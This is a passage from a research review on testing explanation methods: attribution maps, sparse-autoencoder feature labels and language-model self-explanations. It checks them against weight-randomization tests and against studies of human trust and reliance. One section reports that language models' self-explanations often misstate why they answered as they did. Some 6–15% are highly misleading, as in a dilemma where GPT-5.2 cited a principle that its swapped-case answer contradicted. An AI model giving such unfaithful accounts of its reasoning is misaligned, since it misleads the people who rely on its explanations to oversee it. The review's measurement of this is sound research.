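| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
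| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row has only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very large. The students' reasons also show that they mainly looked for race and gender.

The third explanation could match the outputs without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the extreme case. If two features always have the same value and the model uses only the second, a rule that uses only the first will match every output. They call this kind of match "fidelity", but the rule isn't faithful to the model because it uses a feature that the model never uses.

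This procedure would probably pass a weight-randomization test, because it fits its rules to the model's outputs, and the rules would change if randomizing the weights changed those outputs. Yet the students who saw the result were mostly willing to deploy a model that they would have rejected if they had seen how it worked. Passing such a test therefore doesn't ensure that people's trust will be well placed.

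More access to explanations may help people judge whether to trust a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Experts can also accept explanations too easily. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied two popular interpretability tools, using models that predict income from census data. One builds a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and displays the curves. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

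In one study, researchers watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on data with six planted problems. For instance, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants noticed this problem. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

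Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, which suggests that they noticed something odd. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as just as ready for deployment. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favorably for deployment.

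The scrambled charts still used the model's real importance scores, so they could pass a weight-randomization test, just as the gradient map with its ranking reversed could. The ratings of the explanations did not reveal the problem either.

Data scientists with more experience of machine learning were less willing to deploy the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, through interviews, that experts used such tools more cautiously than novices. But in a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found that those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model.

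### A transparent model with missed mistakes

Faithful explanations can also lead people to rely on a model when they shouldn't. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as \$350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. All participants saw the same predictions.

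In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they relied on it no more than people who saw an eight-feature model without its coefficients relied on theirs. They would have done better by relying on it more, because it was more accurate than they were. They did report more trust in the model, rating their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

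The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who didn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result, though the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

A linear model's coefficients are a completely faithful explanation of it, but seeing them made people worse at correcting a large mistake the model made about an apartment with an odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the layout. In their fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't almost disappeared.

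In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's coefficients corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already noticed the strange layouts. If so, asking people to answer first, as most experiments on reliance do, may itself reduce overreliance. These experiments could then underestimate how much people overrely on a model when they see its output from the start.

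### Beating the model alone

Many studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) noticed that in those studies the model alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people helped by the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. As with explanation A in the invented example, people could improve just by agreeing with the model more often, and would have improved further by always agreeing with it.

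Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Explanations for the reviews highlighted influential words, and those for the logic questions were written arguments.

People helped by the model did better than people alone or the model alone on all three tasks, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond showing the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, because people accepted more of its recommendations in both cases. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting evidence for both answers weakened this effect. Bansal and colleagues then tried explaining the second answer only when the model was unsure, but the improvement was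 not significant.

### Mixed effects on trust and reliance

Explanations don't reliably raise trust. According to Kares and colleagues, a review by Rong and colleagues found a positive effect on trust in only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanations or with randomly generated ones. Kares and colleagues' own experiment found no difference in trust between three kinds of attribution map. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, also cautions that explanations raise trust in some contexts and not in others. Even if explanations consistently raised trust, that trust might not be warranted. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two studies of predictive policing. One type of explanation raised stated trust in the first study, but no type improved appropriate trust in either.

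The evidence on reliance is also mixed. Raees and Papangelis list feature-importance explanations, which include attribution maps, among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. They list explanations that demand more thought among the helpful ones. Most of the experiments used people without relevant expertise, and about a third used a simulated AI system, so the results may not apply to doctors or engineers.

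Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), as discussed by Raees and Papangelis, offer a reason why explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. People weigh the effort of checking the model against the value of getting the answer right, so they check more when the stakes are high. By this reasoning, an explanation should help if it makes mistakes easier to spot. A worked calculation does this because the reader can check each step, but a heat map that shows only where to look usually doesn't. Kares and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues, in their HIVE study, found that maps that locate the object well do not necessarily help people judge whether a prediction is correct.

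Changes in people's behavior need as much scrutiny as changes in their ratings. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that give a range of input changes that would alter the model's output. These explanations increased reliance compared with no explanation, but only when participants could see all the relevant features. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the added reliance was on correct outputs.

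Raees and Papangelis also count cognitive forcing among the methods that help. It makes people think before they accept the model's answer, for instance by having them decide first. Users may dislike it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the model was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A developer who chose the design users said they trusted most would have rejected the designs that best protected them from the model's mistakes.

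## Explanation methods that have been put through both kinds of test

Researchers have tested a few attribution methods both with randomized weights and with people, but rarely in the same study. Comparisons usually pair a 2018 result on Inception v3 with results from people who saw maps from a different network. These comparisons are rough, but they give some idea of whether the methods that pass the weight test also help people.

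### Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in one experiment

Kares and colleagues ran an experiment with LIME, Grad-CAM (which passed the weight test in 2018) and Guided Backpropagation (which failed it). They analyzed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with attribution maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method, all made for ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier.

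For each of 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the classifier gets right. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust on five-point scales.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
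| Average error in estimating accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Mathematical metrics on which it did best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups, but it predicted results for single photographs significantly better than only the LIME group. Kares and colleagues had expected Guided Backpropagation to do best because they thought people prefer edges to surfaces.

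This order matches the result of the weight test, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-point gap between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation runs from 0.2 to 4.2 points, and the p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons of ability. The display may also have favored Grad-CAM, whose colors lay over a clearly visible photograph. The Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them, although all participants could see the original just above the map.

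Kares and colleagues also didn't test a group without maps. Predicting at random would give 50% wrong answers, so an error rate of 37% is better than chance, but people might have done as well with the photographs alone. The experiment can show that one map was more useful than another, but not that any of them helped.

Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the groups, but the groups may still differ. For trust in the classifier, the interval for the difference between Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM runs from −0.39 to 0.34, which is consistent with a real difference of a third of a point. That is more than the quarter-point rise in confidence that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found when they showed people a model's coefficients.

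### The mathematical metrics in the same experiment

Guided Backpropagation did best on four metrics. Deleting the pixels it ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence the most, and its scores tracked the rise in confidence most closely when the researchers put pixels back. Its maps also had the lowest entropy, a measure of complexity, and the largest share of their total score inside the box people had drawn around the object. Grad-CAM did best on sparseness and on a second test that put pixels back, and LIME's explanations changed least when the photograph changed slightly.

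The sparseness result is doubtful because sparseness and entropy are both supposed to measure how concise a map is, yet they rank the three methods in opposite orders. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as better. If a high score means a more concise map, as the name suggests, Guided Backpropagation did best on five metrics instead of four.

None of the seven metrics involves randomizing the model's weights. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and other work where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. But auditors are looking for faults, so a method that fails the weight-randomization test on ordinary photographs is a poor choice for them, even if it does well on deletion.

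Kares and colleagues then checked whether people estimated accuracy better for the classes whose maps had better scores. For every metric except deletion and the share of the map inside the box, better scores went with significantly worse estimates for at least one method. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, people did better when the maps were less stable. Neither deletion nor the share inside the box was significantly linked to better estimates for all three methods.

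These associations are based on only 12 classes. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes having accuracy that was easier to guess, so the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

### A map that ignores the classifier

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a control group with uninformative maps in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, as Colin and colleagues did. They asked 320 laypeople to judge whether ResNet-34, another ImageNet classifier, had labeled a photograph correctly. Half the participants judged everyday ImageNet classes and half judged dog breeds.

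Everyone saw the classifier's predicted label and its confidence. Some groups also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that keep the classifier's confidence highest. The control group saw a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Another group saw three training images with the predicted label, chosen because the classifier represented them most similarly to the image being classified.

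| Shown with the label and confidence | Right judgments, ImageNet | Right judgments, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw the map that ignored the classifier. So a map can depend on the classifier without helping people spot the classifier's mistakes.

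These percentages look better than they are. The label was wrong in two-thirds of the photographs the researchers prepared, and in half of those they had altered the image slightly to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered ImageNet photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur. After this adjustment, people with any of the three maps were about 6 to 8 points more accurate than the classifier alone, and people with only the confidence score were 4 points more accurate. One of the three maps did not depend on the classifier, so at least part of the gain did not come from information about the classifier. People with that map rejected labels more often than the other groups, which helps whenever the label is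 wrong.

The researchers then correlated people's accuracy with three common automatic scores, which all measure how well a map locates the labeled object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

The weak correlations are a reason not to use these scores as a substitute for testing with people, but they may understate the relationship. Nguyen and colleagues guaranteed only two viewers for each pairing of image and explanation, so accuracy on a single image is a noisy measure, and noise lowers a correlation. They also used only photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the result concerns whether a well-placed map persuades people to accept a right answer, not whether it helps them catch a wrong one.

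### Planted faults

Noticing that a whole model is faulty is a different task from catching its individual mistakes. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted known faults in image classifiers and examined whether people noticed the faults and whether attribution maps reflected them.

To create one fault, the researchers pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture. They then used SSIM to compare maps from 15 methods with two versions of the map they expected. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the weight test, scored 0.58 and 0.82, and the gradient, which passes it, scored 0.62 and 0.83, so the two methods exposed this fault about equally well.

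To test another fault, they mislabeled 10% of the training images. For these images, every method produced much the same map as it did for a model trained on the correct labels, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. So even the gradient, which had passed the weight test, did not help find the bad labels.

Adebayo and colleagues tested only the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with people, partly because they had used the randomization tests to narrow the choice. They asked 54 people from a university, most with experience of machine learning, to act as testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted labels and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was to be sold. The table shows their average ratings of a sound model and of one that had learned to recognize each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles.

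| Method | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People shown the gradient or SmoothGrad were clearly more willing to sell the sound model, while those shown Integrated Gradients rated the faulty model slightly higher. Adebayo and colleagues did not test that last difference, which may be due to chance, but these participants did not favor the sound model as the others did. All three methods had done well enough on the randomization tests to make the shortlist.

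This study, too, had no group without maps. The faulty model's test photographs also had the planted backgrounds, so people might have become suspicious just from seeing several beagles in canyons. Some participants still recommended the faulty model, even though most people who rated it said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected.

Participants firmly rejected a model with a randomized top layer because its labels were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. They treated a model trained on shuffled labels the same way. People who can see such a model's outputs hardly need a map to reject it.

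### Cues that nobody suspects

A model is harder to catch when its outputs are good but it relies on the wrong features. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied models that rely on a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it. They added a hospital tag to X-rays of prepubescent children's hands, then trained a network to sort X-rays by age group. They counted the network as biased if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the prepubescent group, and as sound if it moved no more than 10%.

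They then used SSIM again to compare maps in three ways. For a tagged X-ray, the ideal map of the biased network would highlight only the tag, so they first measured how closely its maps matched this "tag-only" map. They did the same for the sound network, where a close match is a false alarm. Finally, they compared the two networks' maps for X-rays without a tag, because an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at a tagged image.

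| Method | Biased network and tag-only map | Sound network and tag-only map | The two networks, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation looks best if the engineer already suspects the tag, but it also comes closest to highlighting the tag when the network ignores it. On images without a tag, its maps for the two networks look much alike. Knee X-rays and dog photographs gave the same pattern. The weight test would lead us to expect this, because a printed tag has sharp edges and a method that draws edges will mark it whether or not the network uses it.

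The other methods also gave false alarms. On dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag-only map slightly better for the unbiased network (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71). When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, no method revealed it reliably.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. In the unwarned group, people who saw no explanations gave both the sound and the biased model a median rating of 4, while people who saw SmoothGrad explanations gave the sound model a 4 and the biased one a 3.

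Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because they do not count a rating of 3 as a rejection. That standard is strict, since SmoothGrad did lower the rating of the biased model, and the paper marks the drop as significant. Adding a warning did not lower the rating further. The only group to reject the biased model, with a median rating of 2, had a warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may do so.

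### The results method by method

The table below shows weight-test results for image classifiers alongside results from people. The results on predicting outputs come from Colin and colleagues' three tasks, and the rest come from the studies above. SmoothGrad is listed as passing the weight test because *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts it as a pass, though the book notes that its maps turn into noisy edge drawings instead of pure noise as more weights become random.

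| Method | Weight test | Predicting outputs | Other results from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Passed, though SSIM stayed high | Significant gain on 1 of 3 tasks | Better estimates of accuracy than with Guided Backpropagation or LIME. No significant advantage over a map that ignores the classifier |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed, but contested | No comparison with a group without maps found | Worse estimates of accuracy than with Grad-CAM. No significant difference in trust or satisfaction |
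| Gradient | Passed | Significant gain on 1 of 3 tasks | Sound model rated 1.5 points above a biased one |
| SmoothGrad | Passed, but edges remain | Significant gain on 2 of 3 tasks | Sound model rated 1.8 points above a biased one. Lower rating for a model with an unsuspected cue |
| Integrated Gradients | Contested: the signs change but the outline remains | Significant gain on 1 of 3 tasks | Biased model rated about as highly as a sound one |

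Guided Backpropagation's failure on the weight test is contested because Yona and Greenfeld found that it passes on tasks built so that only part of the image determines the label. The evidence from people on this method is also the weakest in the table, because it comes from a single experiment. A researcher would need to compare Guided Backpropagation with no map to find out whether failing the weight test makes a map useless to people.

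Among the other four methods, results on the weight test do little to predict which ones help people. The gradient passes the test most clearly, but it helped people predict outputs on only one task. Integrated Gradients, whose result on the weight test is disputed, also helped on one task.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A map that ignores the weights can still mark the right region, because a good classifier usually relies on the object it names. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 90 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 10. A program that always outlines the object will mark the right region in those 90, and people who use it may do well on an average photograph. But it will be wrong in the 10 cases that an engineer is trying to find. A weight test would expose this problem, but its effect on the results of a study with mostly ordinary photographs would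 be barely noticeable.

Such a map can also change how people behave without giving them any information about the classifier. It may make them look longer at the photograph, or make them more suspicious, as it may have done for the people in Nguyen and colleagues' control group who rejected more labels. If most labels are wrong, suspicion alone improves people's scores.

Some maps depend on the weights but are too noisy to read. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because their maps were too noisy to be useful. Binder and colleagues argued that this noise can also help a method pass the weight test. SmoothGrad averages some of the noise away, which may be why it helped on more of Colin and colleagues' tasks than the plain gradient did.

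Simplifying maps does not reliably help people. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, people shown Guided Backpropagation maps estimated accuracy better when the maps had lower entropy, but people shown Grad-CAM maps did better when the entropy was higher. Grad-CAM's maps are already coarse, so a simpler one may leave out something useful. This explanation is a guess, and with 12 classes the pattern could also be due to chance.

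A heat map can be easy to read and still not show what matters about the region it highlights. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heat maps of dogs often covered much of the body without picking out a feature that distinguishes the breed. Similarly, a map can highlight a blurred background but can't show that the blur is what matters. The three training images did better on ImageNet because they showed people what the predicted class looks like. For instance, when the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the pictures of lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. The training images were less useful for dogs, because similar breeds looked much the same to a layperson.

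The weight test also has an advantage over users, because it compares two maps of the same image. In the X-ray study, the gradient's maps for the biased and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.37 when there was no tag, so a program with access to both networks could easily have told them apart. (Two sound networks trained separately might differ by as much.) A radiologist has only one network and one map, so she can't tell that her map is different unless she knows what a sound network's map would look like.

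People may also ignore the map when they have something easier to go by. The testers in Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study could recognize the dogs, so they checked the labels. The researchers caution that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about. Such people would have more reason to use the map, but would also find it harder to judge whether the highlighted region makes sense. Most of the laypeople in Nguyen and colleagues' study knew nothing about dog breeds, and none of the maps made them more accurate than the confidence score alone.

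## Explanations of language models and automated judges

Many explanations of language models consist of words instead of heat maps. Some are labels for a part of the model's internal activity, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities." Others are self-explanations, the model's own written accounts of why it gave an answer. Both kinds are easy to read, but Sun (2026) warns in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

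### Labels for internal features

When a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activation vector. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to split the vector into more meaningful parts. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

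$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant. Each $d_j$ is a direction that stands for one feature, and $z_j$ is how active that feature is on the current token. The encoder computes the activities $z_j$ from $x$, and the decoder stores the directions $d_j$. There are many more features than numbers in the vector, but training keeps nearly all the activities $z_j$ at zero on any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one concept, such as legal terminology.

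An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to label them. One model reads passages where a feature is highly active and writes a label. A judge, usually another language model, then uses the label to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score. The procedure is a kind of forward simulation, except that a program predicts the activity of a single feature, rather than a person predicting the output of a whole model.

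### Scores from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the logic of the weight-randomization test to these scores. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models.) They compared trained models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with three random versions of each. The first had the weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the learned ones. The third was like the second but kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

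Heap and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each version and scored 100 features from each. The judge, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, received passages with certain tokens marked and used the feature's label to decide whether the marks were in the right places. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

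On the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did relatively badly on the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the score separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. Its scores were close to chance, which shows that the judge could not find a pattern in everything.

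Examples in the paper's appendix suggest what the judge found in the random models. In the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, one feature was most active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. Someone who knows this can predict the feature's activity very well, even though the model has learned nothing about any of the word's three meanings. Each token enters a random model as a different vector, and enough of that difference remains after the random layers for the autoencoder to detect it.

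A high score therefore shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that training produced the feature, because a feature for a single word can score as well as one for an abstract idea. The score isn't a good measure of the autoencoder either. On a Pythia model with a billion weights, an autoencoder with far fewer features, only four of them active at a time, reproduced the activation vectors much less accurately but had similar interpretability scores.

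Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that did not show in the average score. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

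The researchers don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They point out that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, and that the autoencoder may describe it faithfully. The comparison is less direct than with image maps because each autoencoder has its own features, so the researchers could compare average scores but not two explanations of the same thing. The result is evidence against relying on the score, but it doesn't show whether any particular label depends on the learned weights.

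### Random directions inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good, but one of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the features. The fourth design, TopK, which Heap and colleagues used in most of their experiments, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, mostly the features that appeared most often.

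They then trained autoencoders on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In some versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B with about 160 features active at a time. Explained variance is the share of variation that the autoencoder reproduces. The editing score measures whether changing the features for a word changes one fact and leaves others alone. For example, a successful edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The explained variance results are for an autoencoder design called JumpReLU, and the editing scores are for one called BatchTopK.

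| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder had an interpretability score of 0.90 and the soft-frozen one had 0.88, while guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders.

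That conclusion fits the soft-frozen version much better than the others, but this version is not very random. A direction of length 1 can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a component of length 0.6 that comes from training. That component is large for Gemma-2-2B, where an activation vector has 2,304 numbers and two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen version's encoder was also trained without restriction. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse in the table, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of the features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

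The evidence is stronger for a test called sparse probing. Researchers pick the single feature that best matches a concept, such as positive sentiment, and use it to classify texts. A BatchTopK autoencoder with about 225 active features scored 0.70 whether its decoder was trained or frozen. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, so some are likely to match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Their experiment also doesn't test whether features depend on the language model's learned weights, because even the frozen autoencoders received activations from a trained model. Testing that requires randomizing the language model, as Heap and colleagues did.

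### Changing the label to test the metric

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the metrics by damaging a correct label and checking whether its score fell. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of pets, and the test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It is 0.5 for "animal," 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet."

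The Missing Labels Test makes a concept too narrow by randomly removing half of its positive examples. The Extra Labels Test makes it too broad by marking random inputs as positive until the number of positive examples doubles. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 metrics on real neurons from image and language models and on idealized neurons. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

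AUROC, the measure Heap and colleagues used, and balanced accuracy were among the measures that failed. Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability score estimates balanced accuracy because half of their test passages activate the feature. In the Extra Labels Test, AUROC fell for only 59% of the real neurons and balanced accuracy for only 54%.

Both measures have trouble with rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and a label describes exactly those passages. A damaged label describes those passages and an equal number of others, so half the passages it describes don't activate the feature. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67. But in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a judge using the damaged label gets every active passage right and about one inactive passage in 1,000 wrong, so its accuracy is still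 99.95%.

The choice of passages can also make a good metric unreliable. To save money, some researchers score a label on a mixture of the most active inputs and random ones. Pearson correlation failed the Extra Labels Test with this sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose correct description was known to measure how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, but only 0.66 with the mixed sample.

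A better metric would not solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found. "The word *trainers*" is an accurate label for the feature in the untrained model, so it should score well on F1 or IoU too. Oikarinen and colleagues' tests help researchers choose a metric that detects bad labels, but they still need a random model to find out whether accurate labels describe anything learned in training.

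### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Self-explanations are harder to check against the model's internal activity, so researchers usually check them against its behavior. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Counterfactual simulatability measures whether such expectations are right by having an observer read the explanation and predict the model's answer to a changed question.

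In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predict the models' answers to related questions. The tasks were answering yes-or-no factual questions and choosing the better of two replies to a post. A language model wrote the related questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Among questions with an implied answer, precision was the share where that answer matched the model's real one.

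The explanations had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more precise.

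Chen and colleagues tested whether the measure could detect bad explanations by making the model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision on the factual questions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because an observer might have predicted many of the answers without it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. Five language models served as observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The main measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

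$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observers' accuracy. If it rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is $10/30$, or 33%. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same gain, although the Utility score is 1.14 in the first case and 1.04 in the second. However, when accuracy is already close to 100%, small random changes produce large swings in the gain.

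Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most questions came from real tables of data, and the questions in each pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Explanations improved the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

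The gain varied widely between tasks, with 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them.

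Some models also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and no explanation could help an observer predict this variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited the possible gain for Qwen3-32B to 77.8%. Its actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% must have another cause.

### Alternatives to random weights

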